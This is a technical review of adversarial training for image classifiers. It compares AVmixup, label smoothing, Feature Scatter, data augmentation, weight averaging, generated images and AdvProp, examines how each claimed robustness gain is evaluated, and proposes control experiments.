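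Lee and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier with one feature that predicts the label reliably and d features that predict it weakly. In a small training set, c of the weak features happen to look reliable. Minimising the variance of the output on that training set gives the other weak features zero weight, but on the true distribution each of them should get a weight of c/(cd + 2c + 1). With d = 100 and c = 10, these 90 features should together get 88% of the total weight. Adversarial training also drives their weights to zero, which Lee and colleagues regard as overfitting. They propose soft labels as the remedy, but their theorems do not cover them. Low variance is not enough for robustness, because an attacker may be able to reverse the weak features.

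### How much label smoothing reproduces

As a control, Lee and colleagues added label smoothing to pure adversarial training, with a weight of 0.8 on the true class. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a wide residual network. CW-20 is 20-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| With label smoothing | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
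| AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| Share of AVmixup's gain from smoothing | 6% | 38% | 52% |

Under PGD-20, smoothing gained 4.53 points and AVmixup gained 11.89, so smoothing's gain was 38% of AVmixup's. The share was 27% on CIFAR-100, 42% on SVHN and 32% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For clean accuracy, smoothing's gain was never more than a tenth of AVmixup's.

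The control gives the true class a weight of 0.8, whereas in AVmixup's labels that weight averages 0.55 and varies from 0.1 to 1 between training examples. Stronger smoothing might reproduce more of the gain, or it might do harm. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.8 added 0.58 points under PGD-20, but that is too little evidence to predict the effect at 0.55.

Lee and colleagues also varied γ and the labels, still using PGD in training:

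| γ | True-class weight, clean image to vertex | Weight at the original adversarial example | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 92.88% | 7.43% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 92.59% | 14.07% |
| 1 | 1.0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 91.29% | 42.49% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.70 | 90.12% | 47.36% |
| 2 | 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.55 | 92.63% | 53.19% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.30 | 91.78% | 51.43% |
| 2 | 1.0 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 92.04% | 49.33% |
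| 2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 84.93% | 53.06% |

Robustness collapses when the label for the original adversarial example gives the true class an equal share or less. Clean accuracy stays above 90% in all but one row, so it depends much less on the labels.

PGD-10 accuracy in the fifth row is 53.19%, but the paper's main results give 62.67% for the same attack and the same published settings. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. Label smoothing alone reached 53.49%, so if 53.19% is typical, AVmixup is no more robust than label smoothing under this attack.

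### Attacks unlike those used in training

Lee and colleagues warn that AVmixup may not withstand attacks other than those used in training. On CIFAR-100, it gained 13.32 points under PGD-20 but only 0.48 under CW-20, where label smoothing gained 3.17. They suspect that interpolation makes a model specialize in the kind of images it trains on. To test this, they trained an ordinary classifier with mixup on images with added noise. It classified 94.85% of noisy test images correctly but only 92.56% of clean ones. A model trained on noisy images without mixup did about equally well on both.

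The AVmixup paper reports a check for gradient masking. Adversarial examples made with other models were less effective against AVmixup than white-box attacks, as expected for a model without masking. However, a model can pass this check even when PGD overestimates its robustness.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how label smoothing can cause this. An attacker can lower the model's output for the correct class or raise its output for a wrong one. Smoothing trains the model to treat all the wrong classes alike, which can leave only a weak gradient towards any of them. The gradient for lowering the correct class then dominates, even when it points in a poor direction. The paper's attack first works on one of the two outputs alone and then on the difference between them.

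They also ran a control close to the one missing for AVmixup, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5 without interpolation on the same type of wide network as Lee and colleagues. Smoothing raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under the new attack accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain of nearly six points under PGD was therefore not real robustness. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that smoothing does not give stable robustness, and that larger attack steps, restarts and different starting points can defeat it.

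*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect when the training attack had several steps. With a smoothing factor of 0.5, pure adversarial training scored about half a point higher under PGD and 0.7 points higher under the paper's own attack, which uses a second model to find better directions.

Smoothing had a far larger effect with single-step training. Naseer and colleagues trained a small residual network on FGSM examples that started from large random changes. Increasing the smoothing alone raised its accuracy under PGD from zero to about 75%. A wide network trained in the same way had 72.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 29.7% under their own attack. Training with ten attack steps greatly reduced this masking. AVmixup with ten-step PGD may therefore be less affected than its combination with Feature Scatter, which uses one step.

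### Interpolation and smoothing tested separately

While testing their own method in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023) also trained models with interpolation alone and with smoothing alone. Their interpolation corresponds to γ = 1, and their smoothing softens each label by a random amount. For each model, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20.

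| Test | Neither | Interpolation only | Smoothing only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.83% | 89.60% | 86.33% | 93.97% | +3.87 |
| PGD-20 | 50.80% | 44.70% | 54.78% | 60.96% | +12.28 |

With hard labels, interpolation raised clean accuracy by 3.77 points and lowered PGD accuracy by 6.10. Weaker adversarial examples would have the same effect, and with γ = 1 the training perturbations are on average half their original size. Some training images are nearly clean, so interpolation also has some of the effect of blending.

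With smoothing, the same interpolation raised PGD accuracy by 6.18 points. The interaction is larger than the whole gain of 10.16 points, so crediting smoothing with a fixed share makes little sense. The 38% calculated above measures what smoothing achieved by itself, not its contribution to AVmixup.

The size of the interaction is uncertain because Adachi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. Their 60.96% is also well above Lee and colleagues' best result for PGD training with γ = 1, 47.36%, even though Lee and colleagues used the shorter PGD-10 attack. Adachi and colleagues' models, including the pure adversarial training baseline, did about equally well against white-box attacks and adversarial examples made with other models, so there may be an error in one of the tests.

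Stopping time alone does not explain AVmixup's advantage under PGD. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the baseline began to lose robustness after about 40,000 of 80,000 training steps while AVmixup kept improving, so a late checkpoint would make the baseline look weak. Adachi and colleagues' baseline, which used the same type of network and number of steps, scored 4.46 points higher under PGD-20, almost exactly what label smoothing gained for Lee and colleagues. But when Adachi and colleagues reran AVmixup and chose its checkpoint in the same way, it reached 65.01%, still 14 points above their baseline.

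### Feature Scatter and the 82.31% result

Lee and colleagues got their most striking result by adding AVmixup to Feature Scatter, a training method that Zhang and Wang (2019) proposed in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. Feature Scatter chooses its perturbations without using labels. It matches the network's internal features for a batch of clean images as closely as possible to those for the perturbed batch, then changes the perturbed images to increase the remaining distance. The model trains on these images with smoothed labels.

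Feature Scatter alone reached 69.74% under PGD-20 in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, and adding AVmixup raised this to 82.31%. They tried six pairs of label weights, all with γ = 1:

| True-class weight, clean image to vertex | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter alone | 90.22% | 69.74% | 60.77% |
| 1.0 to 0.5 | 93.07% | 53.42% | 56.72% |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 92.82% | 57.67% | 55.18% |
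| 0.5 to 0.5 | 92.25% | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 91.94% | 74.43% | 62.87% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 92.11% | 78.70% | 62.96% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 92.37% | 82.31% | 71.88% |

Naseer and colleagues list a smoothing factor of 0.5 for Feature Scatter, so the row with a constant weight of 0.5 comes close to adding interpolation without changing the labels. That setting produced 2.03 of the 2.15 points gained in clean accuracy, but only 1.81 of the 12.57 points gained under PGD-20. Most of the PGD-20 gain appeared when the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7 along the line between the image and its adversarial version.

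These labels train the model to be more confident about a perturbed image than about the clean one. PGD searches for changes that make the model less confident in the correct class, so this training may lead PGD in the wrong direction. The rest of the table fits this explanation, since PGD accuracy is lowest where the weight falls along the line and highest where it rises.

AutoAttack shows that Feature Scatter itself is much less robust than PGD suggests. Ma and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using various wide networks:

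| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial | 87.25% | 45.32% | 44.45% |
| Pure adversarial, stopped early | 85.52% | 55.80% | 52.34% |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98% | 69.35% | 36.65% |

Feature Scatter drops from first to last when the attack changes, while early stopping keeps most of its advantage. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that better starting directions alone cut Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD from 52.98% to 38.08%. On CIFAR-100, Naseer and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD as 44.8% with the usual loss and 3.0% with the loss that ignores the scale of the outputs.

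AVmixup seems to have no published AutoAttack result, with or without Feature Scatter. Its paper came out in the same month as AutoAttack. The closest substitute is the attack by Naseer and colleagues, which cut an AVmixup model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% under 100-step PGD to 46.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 1.9%, while pure adversarial training with label smoothing kept 23.4%. The model seems to have combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, since they list smoothing values of 0.5 and 0.7. However, it scored only 72.1% under PGD-20, so it does not exactly reproduce the 82.31% result.

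The original claims also look implausible beside later results. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue has 75.28% robust accuracy, seven points below the 2020 figure for Feature Scatter with AVmixup. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 47.28% under PGD-20, while the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 scored 42.67% under AutoAttack, despite training on 50 million extra synthetic images.

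### Runs that would settle the attribution

Three additional training runs would help to identify the source of AVmixup's gains:

- **Interpolation with hard labels.** Keep γ = 2 and the random positions, but give the true class a weight of 1 everywhere. Adachi and colleagues tested this only at γ = 1, where the perturbations are smaller.
- **Matched smoothing without interpolation.** Train on ordinary PGD examples and draw each true-class weight evenly from 0.1 to 1. This matches both the average softness of AVmixup's labels and their spread, whereas a fixed weight of 0.55 matches only the average.
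- **An early-stopped baseline.** Use pure adversarial training and choose the checkpoint on validation data, with the same rule for every other model.

These runs and AVmixup give four models to compare. All four need testing with AutoAttack, since PGD could again make smoothing appear to add robustness that it does not provide. If the model with matched smoothing is as robust as AVmixup under AutoAttack, interpolation improves only clean accuracy. If the early-stopped baseline is as robust as both, neither smoothing nor interpolation improves robustness.

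## Image augmentation during adversarial training

Augmentations such as mixup, Cutout and CutMix slow robust overfitting, so they seem to add several points of robust accuracy when a paper compares final checkpoints. Early stopping gives the baseline most of the same benefit. Against an early-stopped baseline, mixup has added less than a point, while CutMix combined with weight averaging has added about three points on large networks.

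### Best and final checkpoints

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.6 on SVHN. On ImageNet, it fell by 22.8 points when they continued training a published model. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would miss the problem.

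A regulariser is any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One that slows robust overfitting at all will usually beat a baseline trained for too long, even if it doesn't raise the highest accuracy reached during training.

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, reported both checkpoints for several augmentations. They used pure adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and averaged three runs. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment apply varied colour and shape changes followed by Cutout, and IDBH is Li and Spratling's own method. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

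| Augmentation | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gain at best | Gain at final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips (baseline) | 48.21% | 42.46% | – | – |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | +0.97 | +5.29 |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | +1.52 | +5.63 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | +0.94 | +6.25 |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 48.62% | +0.62 | +6.16 |
| IDBH (strong version) | 50.74% | 49.99% | +2.53 | +7.53 |

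Every augmentation seems to add more than five points at the final checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, most add about a point or less, and the baseline's standard deviation between runs was 0.57 points. Early stopping alone adds 5.75 points to the baseline, more than Cutout or CutMix adds at the final checkpoint.

Comparing final checkpoints is also misleading when training runs differ in length. The public TRADES code stopped training after 76 passes through the data, one pass after its first learning-rate cut, so its last checkpoint was close to its best. When Rice and colleagues kept training, the model's robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. A short schedule can therefore act as early stopping even if the paper doesn't mention early stopping.

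### Mixup and Cutout against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested whether mixup or Cutout could replace early stopping. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying mixup's α from 0.2 to 2.0 and the side of Cutout's square from 2 to 20 pixels. At the end of training, α = 1.4 and a 14-pixel square worked best. The table converts their error rates under ten-step PGD to accuracies.

| Training | Highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the robust peak |
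|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 53.3% | 53.1% (checkpoint chosen on validation data) | 81.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% |

Without early stopping, Cutout and mixup both finish about two points below the early-stopped baseline. With early stopping, Cutout matches the baseline and mixup beats it by 0.4 points. That lead is weak evidence that mixup helps, because it is the best result across several values of α and many checkpoints, with both α and the checkpoint chosen on the test data. Using a learning rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the first cut raised the peak of plain adversarial training by 0.7 points, nearly twice mixup's lead.

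Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images was only 0.2 points less robust than the best one on the test set, so the success of early stopping wasn't mainly due to choosing checkpoints on the test data.

Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping let plain PGD training match TRADES. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They used early stopping for both methods and tested them with a stronger set of attacks, which combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with an attack that targets specific wrong classes. On the model from Rice and colleagues, this set gave almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack (53.38% against 53.42%).

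| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Pure adversarial, trained at 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |

TRADES is 1.1 points more robust than pure adversarial training at the same training budget, but has lower clean accuracy. Raising the budget for pure adversarial training by a fifth closes almost the whole robustness gap, and its clean accuracy stays slightly higher than that of TRADES. The advantage of TRADES in this experiment could therefore come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

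### How weight averaging changes the result

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the model's weights, θ′, and updates it after each training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training updates the weights θ as usual, and the developer tests the model with θ′. The closer τ is to 1, the longer past weights influence θ′. With τ = 0.999, a past set of weights loses half its influence every 693 steps.

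Gowal and colleagues found that averaging model weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. The baseline also used early stopping, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding late checkpoints. Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 passes through the data, so the exact stopping point matters less. It doesn't prevent robust overfitting, because older weights gradually count for less in the average and overfitted ones count for more.

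In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) suspected that averaging model weights would help more if robust accuracy stayed level late in training. They trained 28-layer wide residual networks with TRADES for 400 passes through the training data, cutting the learning rate two-thirds of the way through. For each setting, they trained two models, stopped each early using validation images, and tested the better one with the same set of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used.

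Their training curves, measured with 40-step PGD, show what happens after the cut:

- **Without averaging**, robust accuracy falls with ordinary crops and with Cutout, but stays level with mixup and CutMix. The peaks for crops, Cutout and CutMix are about equal, and mixup's is lower.
- **With averaging**, robust accuracy still falls slowly with crops. With mixup and CutMix it keeps rising, and both finish above the best result for crops. CutMix reaches the highest accuracy of all.

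The first set of curves matches the result of Rice and colleagues, who did not use averaging and found little benefit from augmentation. The second set shows a clear benefit. The two papers therefore measured the effect of augmentation under different conditions, one without averaging and one with it, and their results can differ because the effect of augmentation depends on whether averaging is used.

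The top row of the next table shows this interaction for CutMix. The figure for CutMix alone comes from a separate experiment, in which two CutMix models together reached 56.35%, 3.82 points more than a single CutMix model. The other two rows are Li and Spratling's best-checkpoint results.

| Network | Neither | Averaging only | CutMix only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-layer wide (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 53.66% | 54.44% | 52.53% | 57.50% | +4.19 |
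| 18-layer (Li and Spratling) | 48.21% | 49.18% | 49.73% | 50.57% | −0.13 |
| 34-layer narrow (Li and Spratling) | 45.11% | 45.71% | 45.10% | 45.27% | −0.43 |

Without averaging, CutMix gives the wide network 1.13 points lower robust accuracy than crops do, but with averaging it gives 3.06 points higher. Averaging adds only 0.78 points to crops but 4.97 points to CutMix. These differences are larger than the variation between runs. Across ten models trained with each augmentation and averaging, the standard deviation was 0.39 points for crops and 0.24 for CutMix.

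Li and Spratling found no such interaction on their smaller networks, although they copied the averaging method. Like Rebuffi and colleagues, they found that adding CutMix to averaging helped an 18-layer network, by 1.39 points in one paper and 1.76 in the other. The papers disagree about CutMix without averaging, which gained 1.52 points in Li and Spratling's tests. They also differ in network size, training loss and length of training, so it is unclear which of these produces the large interaction. Testing all four combinations of CutMix and averaging on an 18-layer network with the 2021 recipe would show whether network size is responsible.

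The benefit of CutMix does seem to depend on size. These are the results with averaging for other networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained:

| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| 34-layer | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| 28-layer wide | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| 70-layer wide | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

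On the two smaller networks, CutMix improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so part of its effect may come from trading one for the other. On the wide networks, it improves both. The largest model's robust accuracy was also 60.07% under the full AutoAttack, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain.

With averaging, mixup raised the wide network's robust accuracy by much less, 0.91 points, and the best α was 0.2, which leaves most mixtures close to one of the original images. Rice and colleagues found a best α of 1.4, but they were choosing for accuracy at the end of a long run without averaging, where there is more overfitting for stronger regularisation to prevent.

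Soft labels can't fully explain why some augmentations work better than others. *The Power of Many* attributes mixup's apparent robustness in ordinary training mainly to its soft labels. But in the comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues, Cutout did better than mixup even though it leaves labels unchanged. They suggest that mixup damages the fine detail of an image, while Cutout and CutMix preserve it within each patch.

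### Averaging as an ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging does something similar with snapshots from a single training run. If a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights between those snapshots, then

output of the average weights ≈ average of the snapshots' outputs

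For averaging to improve robustness, the snapshots must be about equally accurate but get different images wrong. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a CutMix run without averaging. The snapshots had nearly the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

They then varied τ. Raising it, which keeps old weights in the average for longer, always improved robustness with CutMix. With crops, the best value was 0.9925, at which old weights lose half their influence in 92 steps, or about one pass through CIFAR-10. Higher values reduced robustness with crops, presumably because the average included too many overfitted snapshots. This is good evidence that CutMix helps by keeping later snapshots useful.

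Their experiment with pairs of independently trained models is harder to interpret. Combining two models gave 55.69% with crops and 56.35% with CutMix. They report these as gains of 1.25 and 3.82 points over a single model, and take the difference as a sign that CutMix produces more varied models. But their single-model figure for crops, 54.44%, is the one they give elsewhere for a model with weight averaging. The gain for crops would be 2.03 points if measured against the 53.66% without averaging.

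One of their results also fits poorly with the idea that averaging helps most when there is little overfitting. With no augmentation, not even crops, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. This 7.47-point gain is larger than the gain with CutMix, even though a network that sees the same images on every pass should overfit more. Averaging may therefore help in a second way, perhaps by smoothing sharp changes between checkpoints.

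The ensemble explanation also requires outputs to be nearly linear in the weights. A direct test would be to average the predictions of the same snapshots and compare the robust accuracy with that of the weight-averaged model. If the explanation is right, the two should be close.

### Harder images and more varied images

Augmentation makes training images both harder to classify and more varied. Li and Spratling designed experiments to separate the two. They measured hardness as

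hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary test images / robust accuracy on augmented test images

using a model trained without augmentation. That model had 46.93% robust accuracy on ordinary images. If rotating the images reduces this to 30%, the rotation has a hardness of 46.93 / 30, or 1.56.

To study hardness, they applied one transformation at a time and increased its strength. To study variety, they held hardness roughly constant and changed one of three things:

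- **The number of transformations.** Each training image received one transformation drawn from a pool of up to ten.
- **The position.** Cutout removed either the same square from every image or a square in a random place.
- **The range of strengths.** The average strength stayed the same while the range around it widened.

More transformations and random positions reduced overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy at the end of training. A wider range of strengths improved clean accuracy for nearly all transformations but clearly improved robustness for only three. Harder augmentations also reduced overfitting and often raised robust accuracy, but usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond a certain hardness, both kinds of accuracy fell even though overfitting continued to shrink. *AROID* (2023), which learns a separate augmentation policy for each image, builds on the same finding.

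A small gap between the best and final checkpoints doesn't show that a method is good, because an augmentation can close the gap by making the model worse throughout training. TrivialAugment almost removed overfitting on the narrow 34-layer network, leaving a gap of 0.14 points, but its best robust accuracy was 42.06%, about three points below the baseline's.

The controlled experiments measured robustness with 50-step PGD, not AutoAttack. They mostly measured it at the end of training, so they show that variety reduces overfitting but give less evidence on whether it raises peak robustness. The hardness measure also failed for some transformations, such as shifting the image sideways, where increasing the strength had no consistent effect.

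IDBH, the method Li and Spratling built from these results, combines flips, a more varied crop, colour and shape changes, and randomly erased rectangles. On the 18-layer network, its final checkpoint (49.99%) beats the baseline's best checkpoint (48.21%), so early stopping can't explain the whole gain. The new crop accounts for only 0.59 points of the improvement. Li and Spratling also searched for the combination of settings that gave the highest robustness and selected checkpoints with PGD on the test set, which may make the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

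Their tests also explain conflicting reports about AutoAugment. Earlier work had found a large gain in robustness under PGD. Li and Spratling reproduced that gain, but under AutoAttack the final model was only half a point better than the early-stopped baseline on the 18-layer network, and it was worse on the narrow one. On the narrow network, the checkpoint selected as best using PGD had 42.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than the final checkpoint's 43.28%. Early stopping therefore needs a reliable attack, as does the final test.

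The results above all come from datasets with similar numbers of images in each class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) studied datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, and found that augmentation alone significantly improved robustness on these too. It also attributes the gain to greater variety in the training images.

### Separating the image from the perturbation

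An adversarial example consists of an image and a perturbation, and either could cause robust overfitting. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) investigated which one does. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, until just before overfitting normally begins, and then continued the run in three ways.

The first continuation left the training data unchanged. The second removed every adversarial example with a loss below 1.5, meaning the model gave the correct class a probability above about 22%. The third kept those images but removed their perturbations. Overfitting fell greatly when the whole examples were removed but remained severe when only the perturbations were. Yu and colleagues conclude that the images, not the perturbations, cause robust overfitting.

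The experiment shows that continuing to train on these easy images is harmful. The broader conclusion is less certain, because removing the perturbations from these images means the model trains on a blend of clean and adversarial examples instead of adversarial examples alone. Clean images can lower robust accuracy in other ways, so robust accuracy may have kept falling for a different reason than it fell in the baseline.

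Yu and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget for the low-loss images, while testing every model at 8/255:

| Budget for low-loss images | Clean, best checkpoint | PGD, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 84.57% | 50.75% | 45.17% | 36.61% |
| 8/255 | 81.92% | 51.96% | 47.74% | 41.42% |
| 16/255 | 77.48% | 56.35% | 49.11% | 46.24% |
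| 24/255 | 74.24% | 54.71% | 46.86% | 44.63% |

Changing only the perturbation reduces the fall between checkpoints from 8.56 points to 2.23, so perturbations clearly affect robust overfitting even if the images are its source. The gain at 16/255 also comes with a 4.4-point loss in clean accuracy, and it appears about three times as large when measured with PGD as with AutoAttack.

In a separate test, they repeatedly applied AugMix, which blends several transformed copies of an image, to the low-loss images in each batch until the share of such images fell below a chosen limit. With a limit of 60%, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and 2.8 at the final one. A limit of 20% raised accuracy under PGD by 3.8 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 2.6. Anyone who tuned the limit using PGD alone would therefore choose a setting that made the model less robust.

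### Generated training images

A generative model can supply new training images instead of altered copies of existing ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the CutMix work, tested a million images from each of three generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, raised the wide 28-layer network's robust accuracy by 6.29 points. Images from the other two generators raised it by 1.55 and 1.07 points.

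They suggest that the diffusion images helped more because they were more varied. For each altered or generated image, they found the most similar image among the training set, the test set and the other images made by the same method. The closest match was a training image for 96% of mixup images and 84% of CutMix images, but for only 22% of diffusion images. It was a test image for another 20% of diffusion images, so the diffusion images covered the training and test sets about equally.

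The experiment also includes a four-cell comparison of CutMix and diffusion images, all with weight averaging:

| Network | Neither | CutMix only | Diffusion images only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-layer wide | 54.44% | 57.50% | 60.73% | 60.73% | −3.06 |
| 70-layer wide | 57.14% | 60.07% | 63.58% | 64.20% | −2.31 |

CutMix adds about three points on its own but little or nothing once the network trains on diffusion images. CutMix and diffusion images seem to solve much of the same problem. With 500,000 extra real photographs, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the larger network's from 65.88% to 66.56%. A gain reported for an augmentation without extra data therefore may not remain when extra data is available.

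The proportion of generated images also needs its own control. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned it for each generator, and a mix of 30% original and 70% generated images worked well for the diffusion model. Training only on the diffusion model's images was better than training only on the originals, but worse than the best mixture. In an earlier experiment with extra photographs, Gowal and colleagues gained 0.95 points just by changing the proportion of original images from 50% to 30%. If a new method uses the better proportion and its baseline doesn't, that gain could be wrongly credited to the method.

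The runs with generated data also used batches of 1,024 images instead of 512 and processed the equivalent of 800 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 400. Both schedules had about 39,000 updates. When originals made up 30% of the images processed, each original was used about 240 times and each generated image about 28 times, while the baseline used each original 400 times. Some of the benefit may therefore come from larger batches or less repetition. A baseline with the same batch size and number of updates would measure the first effect, and the sweep of proportions helps to measure the second.

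### Current results on CIFAR-10

The 64.20% that CutMix and diffusion images reached together, one of the best results from 2021, is about 11 points below the top model in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue. This gap doesn't measure progress in augmentation, because the leading models also differ in size, training data and amount of computation.

Comparisons on the same architecture give much smaller differences. Li and Spratling collected results for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs during training, reached 50.57% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint. Two other methods for reducing overfitting, one that softens labels using the model's earlier predictions and one that raises the loss on easy examples, reached 50.59% and 50.70%. IDBH reached 50.74%. These four regularisers work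 differently but scored within 0.2 points of each other, which suggests that much of their benefit comes from reducing the same overfitting.

Combining regularisers helps, but their effects overlap. On the same network, a milder version of IDBH gave these results:

| Training | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| IDBH | 50.34% | 51.73% |
| IDBH and weight perturbation | 52.27% | 52.46% |

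Weight averaging adds 1.39 points to IDBH alone but only 0.19 when weight perturbation is also used. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reached similar robust accuracy with a simpler training recipe. With IDBH, its best and final checkpoints both had 52.30% robust accuracy with weight averaging and 51.54% without it. Averaging can therefore still help a little when a model shows no robust overfitting.

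Baselines can differ between papers by more than any of these gains, and Hou and Liu's weak baselines are an example. Even on the same type of 18-layer network, the accuracy of Li and Spratling's early-stopped baseline under AutoAttack was almost four points higher than that of Wang and Wang's.

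## Gains in clean accuracy: adversarial examples against random noise and ordinary augmentation

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but a few recipes use adversarial examples to raise it. The best known, AdvProp, added 0.7 points to the clean accuracy of a large ImageNet classifier. Blending clean and adversarial examples without AdvProp's extra layers gave 0.6 of those points. In vision transformers, random perturbations produced almost none of the gain that adversarial ones did. The gain shrinks when the baseline already uses strong augmentation, and most of it disappears when the baseline gets the same amount of computation as the adversarial method. These experiments date from 2016 to 2023, so the size of the effects may differ on current models.

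### How AdvProp works

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, designed AdvProp to improve accuracy on ordinary images, not to defend against attacks. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD on them, using the network's auxiliary batch normalisation layers, to make an adversarial version of each.
2. Run the clean images through the network with its main normalisation layers and calculate the loss.
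3. Run the adversarial images through the same network with the auxiliary layers and calculate the loss.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Clean and adversarial images share every other layer. The auxiliary layers add about 0.5% to the parameter count of the largest original network. The developer discards these layers after training, and every test image then goes through the main layers.

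Xie and colleagues tried mild attacks, with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 and one to five PGD steps. Their "clean" images also go through AutoAugment, so the baseline for AdvProp already uses strong augmentation.

### Adversarial examples or separate layers?

AdvProp adds adversarial examples and auxiliary layers to ordinary training. Xie and colleagues tested adversarial examples without the auxiliary layers by blending clean and adversarial images in a network with shared layers. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images after training with a five-step attack at 4/255. EfficientNets are a family of classifiers, from the small B0 to the large B7. Where the paper gives only the difference between two methods, the table lists an accuracy calculated from it.

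| Network | Clean images only | Blended, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

On EfficientNet-B7, the auxiliary layers account for only 0.1 of the 0.7-point gain. They matter much more on B0, where blending lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and the auxiliary layers recover 0.9, leaving AdvProp slightly behind ordinary training at this budget. On the ResNets, blending lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raises it by 0.4 to 0.8.

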